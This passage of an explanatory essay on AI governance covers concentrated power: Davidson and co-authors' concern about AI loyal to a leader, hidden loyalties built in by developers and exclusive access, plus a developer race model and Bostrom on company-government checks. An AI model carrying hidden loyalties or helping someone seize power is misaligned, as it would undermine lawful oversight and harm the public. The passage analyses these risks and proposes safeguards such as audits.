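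Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, hidden loyalties that a developer builds in, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. The danger could come from a head of government or a company's chief executive. A single national project would be especially risky because it would put the best AI and the armed forces under the same command.

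The proposed remedies are institutional. Developers and governments would adopt rules against AI helping anyone seize power, independent auditors would check systems for hidden loyalties, and several bodies would have access to the best AI so that they could watch each other. For example, a legislature could use its own capable AI to check what the executive was doing. Nobody can test the argument directly, since no such system has existed, but the danger it describes could arise if AI obeyed the wrong people, even if it never escaped human control.

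Having many developers could guard against any one of them controlling the technology, but they might race each other and neglect safety. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger generally grew with the number of teams and with how much each team hated to lose. It also grew when teams knew more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

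Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a catastrophically unsafe system, independently of the others. The risk of at least one such release is 10% with one developer and 41% with five. This comparison overstates the advantage of a single project if rivals can spot each other's mistakes, or if competitors abroad keep going. It also leaves out the chance that the single controller abuses its position. If that chance were more than about 30%, the single project could be more dangerous overall despite being technically safer.

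Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better, but he values having a company and a government that can each block the other, which would make it harder for either to take control alone. The Pentagon dispute is a small example of such a check, and the September ruling weakened it by letting the government penalise the company that refused. A few companies under common safety rules, with courts that can act within days, might keep that check while limiting the race. They would still need a way to slow down together, since a company that pauses alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.
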